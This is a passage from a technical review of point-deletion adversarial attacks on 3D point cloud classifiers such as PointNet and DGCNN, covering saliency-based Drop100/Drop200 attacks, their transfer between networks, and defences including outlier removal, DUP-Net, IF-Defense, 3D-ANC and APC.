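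Levi and Gilboa (2023), in *Robustifying Point Cloud Networks by Refocusing*, found even more redundancy. They ranked points by influence, meaning the number of features for which a point supplies the maximum. A network trained and tested on the 600 least influential points of each object reached 91.0% accuracy, against 91.1% for the 600 most influential. Because they trained a separate network on each set, this shows that the least influential points contain enough information to classify the object, but not that an ordinary network would use them under attack.

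The familiar figure of "a quarter of the cloud" for the size of the critical set depends on how densely the object was sampled. Dovrat and colleagues measured an average of 429 critical points in clouds of 1,024, or 42%, while Wicker and Kwiatkowska found 450 to 500 in clouds of 2,048. Doubling the number of points seems to have hardly enlarged the set, which makes sense because the set can't have more points than the network has features.

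This also weakens one piece of evidence for reading critical points as a target list. Kim and colleagues, whose attack changes as few points as possible, found that about half of the points it chose were critical and that 80% were critical or close to a critical point. They took this as confirmation that critical points are where PointNet is vulnerable. But if their clouds had the usual 1,024 points, about 42% of the points would be critical anyway, so points chosen at random would be critical almost as often. Few points in such a cloud would be far from a critical one, so the 80% figure would be weak evidence too.

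How unevenly the features are shared out may matter more than how many points supply them. Levi and Gilboa measure this with a quantity they call focus. Let $I_i$ be the share of the features for which point $i$ supplies the maximum, in a cloud of $N$ points. Then

$$f = 1 + \frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i \ln I_i$$

where points with no share add nothing to the sum. Focus is 0 if every point supplies equally many features and 1 if a single point supplies them all. Two critical sets of 450 points can differ a lot on this measure.

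They found that stray added points raise focus and missing parts lower it, and that accuracy drops when focus rises above or falls below its usual range in training. On clouds with stray points, relying on the least influential points gave 90.3% accuracy, compared with 43.2% for the most influential. They say it isn't clear that any filtering is a good idea for clouds with missing points. *Target-Guided Adversarial Point Cloud Transformer Towards Recognition Against Real-world Corruptions* (2024) takes a related approach during training, suppressing the parts of the input that the network relies on most so that it learns to use the rest. Suppression alone increased errors on corrupted clouds, and it helped only when combined with an extra training objective.

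VoxNet doesn't fit either reading well. It has no small critical set apart from the 25% of cells that Wicker and Kwiatkowska chose to call critical, yet it lost accuracy faster than PointNet under both random deletion and ISO. They say their results increase their confidence in a link between the critical set and overall robustness, but a comparison of two early architectures that differ in almost every respect can't establish one. A better test would be to train several PointNets that differ only in their number of pooled features, and so in the size of their critical sets, and run the same attack on each. Wicker and Kwiatkowska left out networks that classify 2D views of an object because existing methods for testing image classifiers already apply to those.

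## Ranking points by gradient

The critical set shows which points PointNet uses but not how much each one matters, and many other networks have no such set. In a December 2018 preprint, published in 2019, Zheng and colleagues gave every point a saliency score, which estimates how much the point contributes to the correct answer. The method needs the network's gradients, so it is a white-box attack, but it isn't limited to PointNet.

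They define a point's contribution as the loss $L$ without the point minus the loss with it. Training minimises the loss, which rises as the network's confidence in the correct label falls, so a positive contribution means that the point helps. Measuring contributions directly takes one run of the network per point. A gradient would give an estimate for every point in a single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust the weights. But deletion has no gradient, because a point is either in the cloud or not.

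### Moving a point instead of deleting it

Zheng and colleagues replace deleting a point with moving it towards the centre of the cloud. They take the median x, y and z values as the centre, so that a few stray points can't shift it much. After alignment, all the clouds share this centre, so a point there can't help to tell a chair from an aeroplane. Moving a point to the centre should then have much the same effect as deleting it.

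They checked this on PointNet with thousands of pairs of clouds. In one cloud of each pair they deleted 100 of the 1,024 points, and in the other they moved 100 points to the centre. PointNet gave both clouds the same label in more than 95% of pairs. The score also assumes that the slope of the loss at a point's original position predicts the effect of moving it all the way to the centre, which this check doesn't cover.

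Let $r$ be the point's distance from the centre $c$. The slope of the loss along the line from the centre is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r} = \sum_{j=1}^{3} \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{x_j - c_j}{r}$$

If the loss rises as the point moves inward, this slope is negative and the point is helping. Zheng and colleagues then rescale the distance to $\rho = r^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha > 0$, which grows as the point moves inward. By the chain rule,

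$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \rho} = \frac{\partial L/\partial r}{d\rho/dr} = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial r}\,r^{1+\alpha}$$

The factor $1/\alpha$ is the same for every point and doesn't affect the ranking. Dropping it gives the saliency score:

$$s = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial r}\,r^{1+\alpha}$$

They set $\alpha = 1$. A point at $r = 0.8$ with a slope of −0.5 then scores $0.5 \times 0.8^2 = 0.32$, and a point at $r = 0.2$ with a slope of −1 scores $1 \times 0.2^2 = 0.04$. The outer point's score is eight times as high, although the loss is half as sensitive to its position.

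The ranking should give distance some weight, because the outer point has four times as far to travel. Multiplying the slope by the distance gives a straight-line estimate of the rise in loss, which is 0.4 for the outer point and 0.2 for the inner one. Setting $\alpha = 1$ multiplies by the distance a second time, which is unnecessary for this estimate. Zheng and colleagues describe $\alpha$ as extra flexibility, and found that raising it made the attack slightly weaker.

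### Five deletions at a time

The attack deletes the five points with the highest scores, recomputes all the scores and repeats, so 200 deletions take 40 rounds. (The printed pseudocode has "highest" and "lowest" the wrong way round, but the text and the formula make the intention clear.)

A single ranking made at the start would not account for points that become important only after others are deleted. In the plain version of PointNet, max pooling passes the gradient only to points that supply a maximum, so every other point scores zero. In the six-point example used earlier for ISO, point d would score zero until c was deleted, even though deleting both flips the label. Recomputing the scores after every deletion would be even more exact. Zheng and colleagues found that more rounds did more damage, but each round requires another backward pass.

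They also noticed that the deleted points always formed clusters. Recomputing the scores probably contributes to this. When a point is deleted, a close neighbour often takes over its role, scores highly in the next round and is deleted too.

Even when recomputed, the score can overrate a point that has a near-duplicate beside it. The slope measures how the loss changes as the point moves, and it can be steep even though deleting the point changes almost nothing, because the near-duplicate remains.

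### Results on three networks

Zheng and colleagues tested PointNet and two successors. PointNet++ applies small PointNets to nested regions of the cloud to pick up local detail. DGCNN links each point to its nearest neighbours and computes features from the links. The table gives percentage accuracy on ModelNet40 with up to 200 of the 1,024 points deleted.

| Network | Random points | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
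|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87.7 | 44.3 | 91.4 |
| PointNet++ | 88–90 | 58.5 | 91.1 |
| DGCNN | 89–91 | 64.2 | 91.3 |

The best critical-set rule tested deleted the points that supplied the most pooled features, updating the counts as points were removed, and reduced PointNet's accuracy to 58.1%. The rule doesn't account for which label each feature supports, which may be why it did less damage than ranking by gradient. Deleting 600 points by saliency score brought PointNet's accuracy close to zero, while deleting 600 at random left it above 80%.

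The networks ranked in the same order on 3D-MNIST, a set of 3D handwritten digits, where PointNet fell to 49.2%, PointNet++ to 59.5% and DGCNN to 76.4%. Zheng and colleagues called DGCNN the most robust of the three and suggested that its mix of local and global information compensates for missing points.

Deleting the points with the lowest scores raised accuracy slightly, which the researchers compare to removing noise. However, this method can't be used to clean up a scan before classifying it, because the scores depend on the loss for the correct label, which isn't yet known.

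Gradient ranking is also not the strongest known attack. Interpolating from Wicker and Kwiatkowska's results suggests that ISO would reduce PointNet's accuracy to about 25% after deleting the same share of points, although they attacked a separately trained copy of the network.

### Point detachment

The point-detach attack that Yang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* accounts for the points that remain after a deletion. It scores a point by how far each pooled maximum would fall without it, and uses a first-order estimate only for the effect on the class output. A point with a near-duplicate therefore correctly gets a low score.

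The attack deletes one point per round, so 200 deletions take 200 rounds. It also requires each pooled feature to come from a single point, which is true of plain PointNet but not of DGCNN, whose features mix neighbouring points.

### Drop100 and Drop200

Later researchers turned Zheng and colleagues' attack into two standard tests. Drop100 deletes the 100 most salient points from each object and Drop200 deletes 200, usually from clouds of 1,024 points. Both tests measure the model's accuracy on the remaining points. *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models* (2025) still reports Drop200 results separately.

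Deleting a fixed number of points makes networks easy to compare, but it doesn't show how few deletions would have been enough. An object that the network mislabels after 15 deletions counts the same as one that takes 195. A fixed number is also a different share of the cloud at different densities, since 200 points are about 20% of a cloud of 1,024 but only about 10% of a cloud of 2,048. Implementations also differ in how many points they delete per round. Naderi, Dinesh and colleagues (2022), in *No-Box Attacks on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, deleted ten instead of five.

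The reported "attack success rates" are simply error rates. PointConv, a network that applies convolutions directly to points, classified 88.47% of the intact objects correctly and 77.99% after Drop100. The reported success rate of 22.01% covers all its errors, including the 11.53% of objects it had misclassified before any points were deleted. By this measure, deleting 100 random points has a success rate of 11.01%, slightly lower than deleting none. The damage done by choosing points well is the difference between 22.01% and 11.01%.

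### Deletions that carry over to other networks

An attacker without access to a network could use a different one to choose which points to delete, and hope that the deletions also fool the first. Zheng and colleagues chose points using PointNet, and deleting them still considerably reduced the accuracy of PointNet++ and DGCNN. Naderi and colleagues measured this transfer between four networks under Drop100. The table gives the percentage of ModelNet40 objects misclassified, with the attacked network at the top of each column.

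| Points chosen on | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN | PointConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 40.0 | 17.9 | 17.0 | 15.6 |
| PointNet++ | 14.2 | 19.7 | 12.3 | 10.4 |
| DGCNN | 18.5 | 19.0 | 25.5 | 17.5 |
| PointConv | 11.9 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 22.0 |
| No network (random) | 13.8 | 11.7 | 10.2 | 11.0 |

How well an attack transfers depends heavily on the pair of networks. Deleting points chosen on DGCNN harms PointNet++ almost as much as deleting points chosen on PointNet++, and it raises the error of all three other networks by about 5 to 7 percentage points more than random deletion does. Points chosen on PointNet++ barely transfer, and PointNet has a lower error after losing the points important to PointConv than after losing random ones.

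Pang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance*, marked the 200 most salient points for several networks. The points lay in similar regions for every network, such as the head, wings and tail of an aeroplane. This is compatible with the previous finding if networks rely on the same regions but on different points within them. Deleting the points that one network uses would then leave neighbours that another can use. Pang and colleagues based an attack on the shared regions, but it moves points rather than deleting them, so its success doesn't show whether deletion would also work.

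### Choosing points from shape alone

Naderi and colleagues also looked for a rule that needs no access to the attacked network, not even to its outputs. They computed 14 geometric features for each point, including its distance from the cloud's centroid, the number of points within a radius of 0.1, and its distance from the weighted average of its neighbours, which tends to be large at edges and corners. They then used linear regression to predict saliency scores from these features.

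The scores for the regression came from PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN, so building the rule still requires gradients from some network, but applying it to a new target does not. The rule takes 0.06 seconds per object, compared with 1.41 seconds for the gradient-based Drop100.

The regression explained about 94% of the variation in the scores, but this overstates how well it finds the most salient points. Naderi and colleagues fitted it only to points that were already among the most salient, whereas an attacker has to pick them out of the whole cloud. When they applied it to the whole cloud, just over half of the 200 predicted points were among the true top 200. Some of the fit may also be automatic, because distance from the centre is one of the features and the saliency score already includes it as $r^{1+\alpha}$.

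The geometric rule still raised error rates substantially. On PointConv, which was not used in the fitting, Drop200 gave an error rate of 30.1% with the rule, compared with 35.9% using PointConv's own gradients and 11.9% when points were dropped at random. The rule fell much further short of the gradients on PointNet, where the error rates were 38.1% with the rule, 67.0% with gradients and 14.1% at random.

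The most surprising result was on PointNet++, where a version of the rule fitted only to DGCNN's scores caused 20.9% error under Drop100, slightly more than the 19.7% from PointNet++'s own gradients. This result, from Naderi and colleagues' own figures, contradicts their statement that an attack without access to the model can't beat one with full access. Gradient ranking evidently misses some of the most damaging deletions, so accuracy under Drop100 or Drop200 is not worst-case accuracy.

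### Undefended networks in 2025 and 2026

Most newer deletion results come from papers that propose defences and test an undefended network for comparison. *3D-ANC* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested PointNet, DGCNN and Point Cloud Transformer (PCT), a 2021 network that uses attention to combine information from across the cloud. *APC* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the same three networks as Zheng and colleagues. Its datasets were ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN, which contains scans of real objects in 15 categories, with noise and many missing points.

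The table gives accuracy, in per cent, after saliency-based deletion. The 2018 results are from Zheng and colleagues and the 2022 results are from Naderi and colleagues, both for 200 deletions.

| Test | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN | Other network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40, 2018 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 64.2 | – |
| ModelNet40, 2022 | 33.0 | 61.8 | 56.5 | PointConv: 64.1 |
| ModelNet40, 2025 | 65.0 | – | 69.6 | PCT: 82.9 |
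| ModelNet40, 2026 | 36.1 | 58.8 | 58.1 | – |
| ScanObjectNN, 2026 | 45.9 | 63.0 | 62.8 | – |

The 2025 scores cannot be compared with the other rows because Huang and colleagues used clouds of 2,048 points. Comparisons within each row are safer.

PointNet is still the most fragile network in every test. Later tests did not reproduce DGCNN's lead over PointNet++. PointNet++ was ahead by about five percentage points in 2022, and in 2026 the two differed by 0.7 points, which is within sampling error for 2,468 test objects. DGCNN is also slightly more accurate on intact objects, so its accuracy falls a little more than PointNet++'s in both of Jung and colleagues' tests. The original order may have been due to the particular copies of the networks that Zheng and colleagues trained.

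PCT did far better than DGCNN under the same attack, so it is the best candidate for a more robust architecture, but this rests on only one study. A network can also score well because its gradients identify its weak points poorly, as seems to be the case for PointNet++. Attacking PCT with points chosen using other networks, or by shape alone, would help show which explanation is right.

PointNet lost 34.5 percentage points on ScanObjectNN and 51.5 on ModelNet40. As with KITTI, the smaller loss doesn't show that real scans are harder to attack, because ScanObjectNN has fewer classes that an object could be mistaken for, and a network trained on it has already learned from objects with gaps.

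### When people misread the object too

Zheng and colleagues report that people also mistook several of the reduced clouds for other objects. Their first example is a bench that had lost only 5% of its points. They see this as a strength of the method because it suggests that the method finds the parts people rely on, such as the base of a lamp.

This is a problem for an attack, though, because an adversarial example is supposed to be an input that the network gets wrong although the right answer is still clear. If a person looking at the remaining points would also name a different object, the network's answer is reasonable, and it is misleading to say that the attack fooled it. Zheng and colleagues do not report how many such cases there were, so we cannot subtract them from the 55.7% of objects that PointNet misclassified.

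Other findings suggest that the problem extends beyond a few pictures. Naderi and colleagues take the success of their geometric rule as evidence that important points belong to the object itself and make an aeroplane, for example, recognisable. If so, deleting them makes the object unrecognisable to anyone. This could also explain some of the transfer between networks, which researchers usually treat as a shared flaw. Some ModelNet40 labels are also hard to tell apart before any points are deleted. Huang and colleagues point out that people might struggle to tell its desks from its tables, or its night stands from its dressers, so losing a little detail could change the label.

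An "attack success rate" can therefore include objects the network misclassified before the attack, objects nobody could identify from the remaining points, and objects a person would still recognise. Only errors on recognisable objects show that the network is more fragile than human judgement. Errors on unrecognisable objects also matter for a driving system, because a car is still on the road even if its points are missing from the scan. A better classifier can't recover the missing information, so preventing these errors may take better data or a way to detect that points are missing.

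The number of deleted points barely distinguishes these cases, because 200 scattered deletions leave small gaps while 200 clustered ones can remove a chair's legs. The Hausdorff distance, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* lists among the usual measures for clouds of different sizes, would be more informative. It is the largest distance from any original point to its nearest surviving point, which shows how big the worst hole is. Measured in the other direction, it is always zero, because every surviving point is also in the original cloud. A more direct test would be to show people the reduced clouds and count an attack as successful only if they can still name the object.

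## Repairing the input or retraining the classifier

Defences against deleted points either repair the cloud before classification or retrain the classifier to handle incomplete clouds. Researchers designed most of these defences mainly for attacks that add or move points. The main reported figures often average over several attacks, which can hide a weak result on deletion. The results in this section come from Drop100, Drop200 and similar tests, which delete the points with the highest saliency scores.

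### Outlier removal

Statistical outlier removal (SOR) is an older method for cleaning 3D scans. It deletes points that lie unusually far from their neighbours. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *DUP-Net*, used it as a defence. For each point they computed $d_i$, the average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours, and kept the point only if

$$d_i < \bar{d} + \alpha\sigma$$

where $\bar{d}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these distances over the whole cloud. They set $k = 2$ and $\alpha = 1.1$.

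SOR works well against attacks that move points, because they usually push some points off the surface. One such attack cut PointNet's accuracy to 0.7%, and SOR brought it back to 81.4%. After Drop200, however, PointNet scored 39.1% without a defence and 36.8% with SOR.

A filter that only deletes points can't restore a missing part of an object. In plain PointNet, removing more points can't raise the pooled maxima, so any maximum that the attack has lowered stays low.

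SOR can also make a hole bigger. Deleting the middle four points from a row of 20 spaced 1 cm apart leaves two rows of eight with a 5 cm gap between them. With $k = 2$, an interior point of either row has $d_i = 1$ and an end point has $d_i = 1.5$. The cut-off is about 1.36, so SOR deletes all four end points and widens the gap to 7 cm. The effect is weaker on a real surface, because a point on the rim of a hole usually has close neighbours along the rim.

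When Huang and colleagues deleted 200 of the 2,048 points in ModelNet40 objects, statistical outlier removal (SOR) raised PointNet's accuracy from 65.0% to 69.0% but lowered PCT's from 82.9% to 79.0%. SOR can improve accuracy because it can also weaken the features that support the wrong label. The attack chose its deletions for the unfiltered cloud, so any further change may correct a narrow misclassification.

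### Upsampling with DUP-Net

Zhou and colleagues' full defence, DUP-Net, runs SOR and then passes the cloud to PU-Net, a neural network trained on small patches of 3D models to produce a denser, more even set of points on the same surface. In DUP-Net, it turns 1,024 points into 2,048 or 4,096, depending on the version.

The table gives PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40, in per cent, for each part of the defence and for both together.

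| Defence | Intact | Drop100 | Drop200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3 | 63.2 | 39.1 |
| SOR | 86.5 | 60.0 | 36.8 |
| Upsampling | 87.5 | 67.7 | 48.1 |
| DUP-Net (SOR, then upsampling) | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.7 |

The abstract of *DUP-Net* reports an accuracy gain of 9.0% when 200 points are deleted, but that gain comes from upsampling alone. The complete DUP-Net gains 4.6 percentage points. Even the larger gain recovers less than a fifth of the accuracy PointNet lost.

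Upsampling works better on sparse regions than on holes because it adds points close to existing ones. If an attacker deletes every other point along part of the row, the spacing there grows to 2 cm, and one new point between each pair of neighbours restores it to 1 cm. If the attacker deletes four neighbouring points, new points beside the remaining ones leave most of the gap open. Saliency attacks tend to delete clusters, so they mostly make holes. *IF-Defense* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2020) shows an aeroplane that has lost its nose, and DUP-Net makes the rest of the aeroplane denser without rebuilding the nose.

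The extra density can itself reduce accuracy, because DGCNN's links between neighbouring points change when the cloud has two or four times as many points. In Wu and colleagues' tests, DUP-Net reduced DGCNN's accuracy on intact objects from 91.5% to 53.5%. Zhou and colleagues had seen the same problem when they deleted points chosen using PointNet. DGCNN then scored 67.9% without DUP-Net and 26.7% with it.

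### Rebuilding the surface with IF-Defense

To fill a hole, a defence needs information about what usually goes there. IF-Defense gets this from an implicit function, a neural network that takes any position in space and estimates the probability that it lies inside the object. The object's surface is the boundary where this probability crosses a set value. Wu and colleagues trained the network on complete 3D models from ModelNet40 and the larger ShapeNet collection, so it can often continue a surface past the last remaining point.

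The defence runs in four steps:

1. Remove outliers with SOR.
2. Summarise the remaining cloud as a short list of numbers, the shape code, from which the implicit function predicts a surface.
3. Duplicate points at random until the cloud has its usual number.
4. Adjust all the positions over 200 small steps. One loss term pulls the points towards the predicted surface, and another pushes each point away from its five nearest neighbours so that the points spread out.

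Wu and colleagues also tried a simpler version, which turns the predicted surface into a mesh and samples new points from it. This version can lose thin parts. It left a chair without legs, and PointNet classified the result as a monitor.

The next table compares the defences that Wu and colleagues tested on ModelNet40, with 1,024 points per object. The IF-Defense results are for the version that adjusts point positions, with the stronger of their two implicit networks. Adversarial training, covered below, trained on clouds with moved points.

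| Defence | PointNet, intact | Drop100 | Drop200 | DGCNN, intact | Drop100 | Drop200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 64.7 | 40.2 | 91.5 | 75.2 | 55.1 |
| SOR | 87.9 | 64.8 | 42.6 | 88.6 | 64.7 | 59.4 |
| DUP-Net | 87.8 | 67.3 | 46.9 | 53.5 | 44.5 | 36.0 |
| Adversarial training | 88.3 | 70.1 | 49.0 | 90.2 | 75.5 | 55.4 |
| IF-Defense | 87.6 | 77.4 | 64.6 | 89.2 | 83.4 | 73.2 |

Against Drop200, IF-Defense raised the accuracy of PointNet++ from 69.0% to 79.1% and of PointConv from 64.0% to 74.5%, recovering about half of what each network had lost. These results come from classifiers retrained on both original and restored clouds. Without that retraining, IF-Defense lowered accuracy on intact objects by up to 5%. Retraining alone changed accuracy under attack by less than two percentage points.

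IF-Defense helped less when Wu and colleagues chose the deletions on a different network from the one being tested. When they used PointNet to choose the 200 points, the defense raised accuracy only from 79.9% to 80.0% for PointNet++, from 76.3% to 77.2% for PointConv and from 73.1% to 76.9% for DGCNN. Restoring a missing part should help no matter which network chose the points, so much of the larger gain may come from disturbing deletions tuned to one network, and less from recovering the shape.

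A shape model can also complete the wrong object. If the attack has removed the points that distinguish a chair from a stool, the shape code may describe a stool, and the defence would then produce a convincing stool.

IF-Defense can lower accuracy on real scans even when they have not been attacked. When Jung and colleagues ran it on ScanObjectNN, PointNet's accuracy on unattacked objects fell from 80.4% to 43.3%. After point deletion, accuracy was 38.7% with the defence and 45.9% without it. This is probably because the implicit function was trained on clean, complete models and reconstructs ordinary scans poorly. They also measured a running time of 3.2 seconds per object, which is far too slow for a moving car.

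### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model is trained to turn random noise into realistic shapes by removing the noise in small steps. The defence adds some noise to the suspect cloud, then uses the model to remove it. The added noise masks small adversarial movements of points, and the model is unlikely to recreate them because it was trained only on normal shapes.

A deletion attack leaves no false movements for the model to remove. The model can shift the surviving points, but after a small amount of noise they probably stay too close to their starting positions to cover a large hole. More noise would let the model change the object's shape more, but could also turn it into a different object.

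Huang and colleagues tested a 2023 defence of this kind, PointDP, with five steps of noising and five of denoising. They deleted 200 of the 2,048 points from objects in ModelNet40 and ShapeNet. Across three networks and the two datasets, PointDP changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +4.1 percentage points. For PointNet on ModelNet40, accuracy was 69.1% with PointDP and 69.0% with SOR. PointDP did much better against attacks that move points, raising DGCNN's accuracy from 0% to 63.4% under one of them.

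### Training on attacked or partial clouds

Adversarial training adds attacked examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. The network then has to learn features that survive the attack. Most versions for point clouds train on examples with moved points, so they may not help with missing ones.

Four groups have measured how adversarial training on moved points affects accuracy after points are deleted, and their results disagree. The most recent study is *Beyond Defenses* (Alonso, Li and Li, 2026). The table shows how many percentage points this training added to accuracy after deletion on ModelNet40, compared with ordinary training.

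| Study | Deleted points | PointNet | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 200 of 1,024 | +8.8 | +0.4 |
| Huang and colleagues | 200 of 2,048 | −28.7 | −10.5 |
| Jung and colleagues | not given | +23.0 | +9.3 |
| Alonso and colleagues | 100 of 2,048 | +0.3 | +0.6 |

The studies differ in the attack used for training, how far it could move points, and the density of the clouds. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, so knowing that a network had "adversarial training" is not enough to predict whether it will be robust to point deletion.

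Training with missing points is a more direct approach. Some early evidence for it comes from an experiment in which Zhou and colleagues tested whether a random deletion step that gradients can pass through would protect PointNet as well as SOR does. They trained a PointNet that dropped points with probability one half just before max pooling, and attacked it directly. They judged the idea a failure because the network scored 0% against two attacks that moved or added points. Under Drop200, however, it scored 54.5%, compared with 48.1% for upsampling and 43.7% for DUP-Net.

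This fits the account of redundancy given earlier for PointNet. If half of the points may be missing during training, the network can't rely on any one of them, so training favors spreading the evidence for a label over many points. Mixing objects seems to be less reliable. PointCutMix, which replaces part of one training cloud with points from another, raised accuracy after deletion in only one of the six combinations of network and dataset reported by Huang and colleagues.

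### Separating the classes with 3D-ANC

*3D-ANC*, which Huang and colleagues published in November 2025, changes the last stage of the classifier. A classifier ends by turning each object into a list of numbers, its feature vector, and comparing that vector with one stored direction per class. If the directions for two classes lie close together, a small change in the features can switch the label. Huang and colleagues spread the directions as evenly as possible, so that every pair of the $K$ classes has the same cosine:

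$$\cos(w_i, w_j) = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

Three classes would sit 120 degrees apart. The 40 classes of ModelNet40 sit about 91.5 degrees apart, close to a right angle.

The training loss pulls each object's features towards the direction of its class. Fixing the directions from the start slightly reduced PointNet's accuracy on intact objects, partly because ModelNet40 has about 900 chairs but fewer than a tenth as many bowls. Huang and colleagues therefore let the whole arrangement rotate during training while keeping the angles fixed. A second loss term deals with classes of similar shape, such as desks and tables. For an object with features $h$, it is

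$$-\cos(h, \bar{h}_k) + \cos(h, \bar{h}_{k'})$$

where $\bar{h}_k$ is the average for the object's own class and $\bar{h}_{k'}$ the average for the closest other class. Minimising it pulls the object towards its own class and away from its nearest rival.

None of this restores missing points, but it may help because the features have to change more before the label changes. The table gives accuracy in per cent with 200 of 2,048 points deleted.

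| Dataset and network | Undefended, intact | Undefended, deleted | 3D-ANC, intact | 3D-ANC, deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40, PointNet | 86.2 | 65.0 | 87.1 | 80.4 |
| ModelNet40, DGCNN | 88.9 | 69.6 | 90.9 | 84.6 |
| ModelNet40, PCT | 89.6 | 82.9 | 91.0 | 82.2 |
| ShapeNet, PointNet | 78.6 | 57.4 | 74.1 | 69.4 |
| ShapeNet, DGCNN | 80.5 | 68.3 | 82.0 | 73.1 |
| ShapeNet, PCT | 77.5 | 66.1 | 76.0 | 64.0 |

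PointNet and DGCNN benefit from the defence on both datasets, while PCT does slightly worse with it. These effects are much smaller than in the main result, where DGCNN's average accuracy over five attacks rises from 27.2% to 80.9%. The gains against individual attacks range from 15.0 percentage points, for deletion, to 84.3.

3D-ANC also runs SOR before classifying. SOR alone raised PointNet's accuracy by 4.0 percentage points on ModelNet40 and DGCNN's by 8.4 on ShapeNet. In the ShapeNet test, plain DGCNN with SOR scored 76.7%, better than 3D-ANC's 73.1%.

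### Learned corrections with APC

Jung and colleagues' *APC* (Adversarial Point Counterattack, April 2026) returns to repairing the input. A small network takes each point, its nearest neighbours and a summary of the whole cloud, and outputs a shift for that point. Adding these shifts to the attacked cloud gives the corrected one. APC is trained on pairs of clean and attacked clouds while the classifier stays fixed.

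APC moves points but doesn't add any, so it can cover a hole only by shifting neighbours into it. One of its training losses gives it little reason to do so. This loss averages, over the points of the corrected cloud $\tilde{x}$, the squared distance to the nearest point of the clean cloud $x$:

$$L_{\text{geo}} = \frac{1}{|\tilde{x}|}\sum_{p' \in \tilde{x}} \min_{p \in x} \lVert p' - p \rVert^2$$

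When an attack only deletes points, every remaining point is also in the clean cloud, so this loss is zero if APC leaves the cloud unchanged, however large the hole. Only the other two losses, which compare the classifier's features for the two clouds and check the predicted label, can train APC to compensate for missing points.

Jung and colleagues compared APC with hybrid training, which retrains the classifier on several kinds of attack. Both methods were trained on deletion and on two kinds of attack that move points, so deletion was not new to either. Each table cell gives accuracy on intact objects, then accuracy after deletion. PointNet's undefended score on ModelNet40 suggests the deletion attack was about as strong as Drop200.

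| Dataset and network | No defence | Hybrid training | APC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40, PointNet | 87.6 → 36.1 | 86.6 → 75.5 | 86.6 → 79.4 |
| ModelNet40, PointNet++ | 89.1 → 58.8 | 88.9 → 84.1 | 87.8 → 75.9 |
| ModelNet40, DGCNN | 90.1 → 58.1 | 88.2 → 68.9 | 87.4 → 75.4 |
| ScanObjectNN, PointNet | 80.4 → 45.9 | 79.1 → 64.7 | 80.6 → 59.9 |
| ScanObjectNN, PointNet++ | 86.5 → 63.0 | 85.8 → 73.8 | 86.4 → 74.9 |
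| ScanObjectNN, DGCNN | 87.4 → 62.8 | 85.7 → 79.3 | 87.8 → 76.2 |

APC has the best average over all attacks for every network on both datasets, but against deletion each of the two methods does better in three comparisons. Both reduce accuracy on intact objects only slightly, and unlike IF-Defense, both still work on real scans. Both involve training on deletions, and their gains against deletion are among the largest reported.

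APC has the practical advantage of not requiring a new classifier. It takes 0.002 seconds per object, and an APC trained on PointNet can also protect DGCNN. Jung and colleagues report only averages over all attacks for this transfer, so it isn't clear how well it works against deletion.

### Manifold-aligned regularisation

Alonso and colleagues (May 2026) start from the idea that a classifier should barely react to changes that leave an object's surface the same. Their method, Manifold-Aligned Point Recognition (MAPR), gives the network 17 extra numbers for each point, which describe the local curvature and how the points are spread around it at several scales. During training, MAPR also makes a slightly rotated and jittered copy $X'$ of each cloud $X$ and penalises

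$$\frac{D(p, q)}{\lVert \Phi(X) - \Phi(X') \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the network's predictions $p$ and $q$ for the two clouds, $\Phi$ stands for the extra numbers, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty is large when the prediction changes a lot but the surface barely does.

MAPR's average gain across eight attacks on ModelNet40 was 20.02 percentage points, but almost none of it came from deletion attacks. With 100 of 2,048 points deleted, MAPR was slightly less accurate than ordinary training on four of the five networks tested, with accuracy falling from 87.9% to 87.8% on PointNet and from 89.2% to 88.0% on DGCNN. This is unsurprising, since the copies used in training have shifted points but no missing ones.

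The test also left little for a defence to recover, because ordinary networks lost only about one to two percentage points of accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues deleted the same share of the cloud (50 of 1,024 points), PointNet's accuracy fell from 88.3% to 75.5%. Alonso and colleagues may have ranked the points only once instead of recomputing the scores between deletions, which would weaken the attack, and their denser clouds probably reduced the loss too. They did not test 200 deletions.

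On ScanObjectNN, MAPR raised accuracy after deletion on four networks and lowered it on PointNet++, from 77.8% to 72.1%. Accuracy on intact objects changed in the same direction and by a similar amount for each network. MAPR therefore mostly changed the networks' overall accuracy and had little effect on how much they lost to deletion.

### Attacks designed with the defence in view

Most of the results for repaired inputs have the same weakness in that the attacker chose which points to delete using only the undefended classifier, and the researchers applied the defence afterwards. An attacker who knew about the defence would choose different points. An adaptive attack chooses them by treating the defence and the classifier as one system.

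Such attacks have been very effective against DUP-Net. Zhou and colleagues had argued that SOR would hinder attackers because it has no useful gradient. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (2020) points out that the upsampling network does have one, so an attacker can join it to the classifier and calculate how each input point affects the final label. Attacks that used this method to move points succeeded against DUP-Net 100% of the time.

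Wu and colleagues built an adaptive attack against their own IF-Defense. They couldn't follow gradients through SOR and the 200 adjustment steps, so they attacked the implicit function directly, trying to distort the surface it predicts. Accuracy fell to between 60% and 66% on the four networks, compared with 86% to 87% under an ordinary attack that moved points. Another adaptive attack might do more damage. This one also appears to move points, so it doesn't show how well IF-Defense would work against deletions chosen so that the implicit function couldn't fill them.

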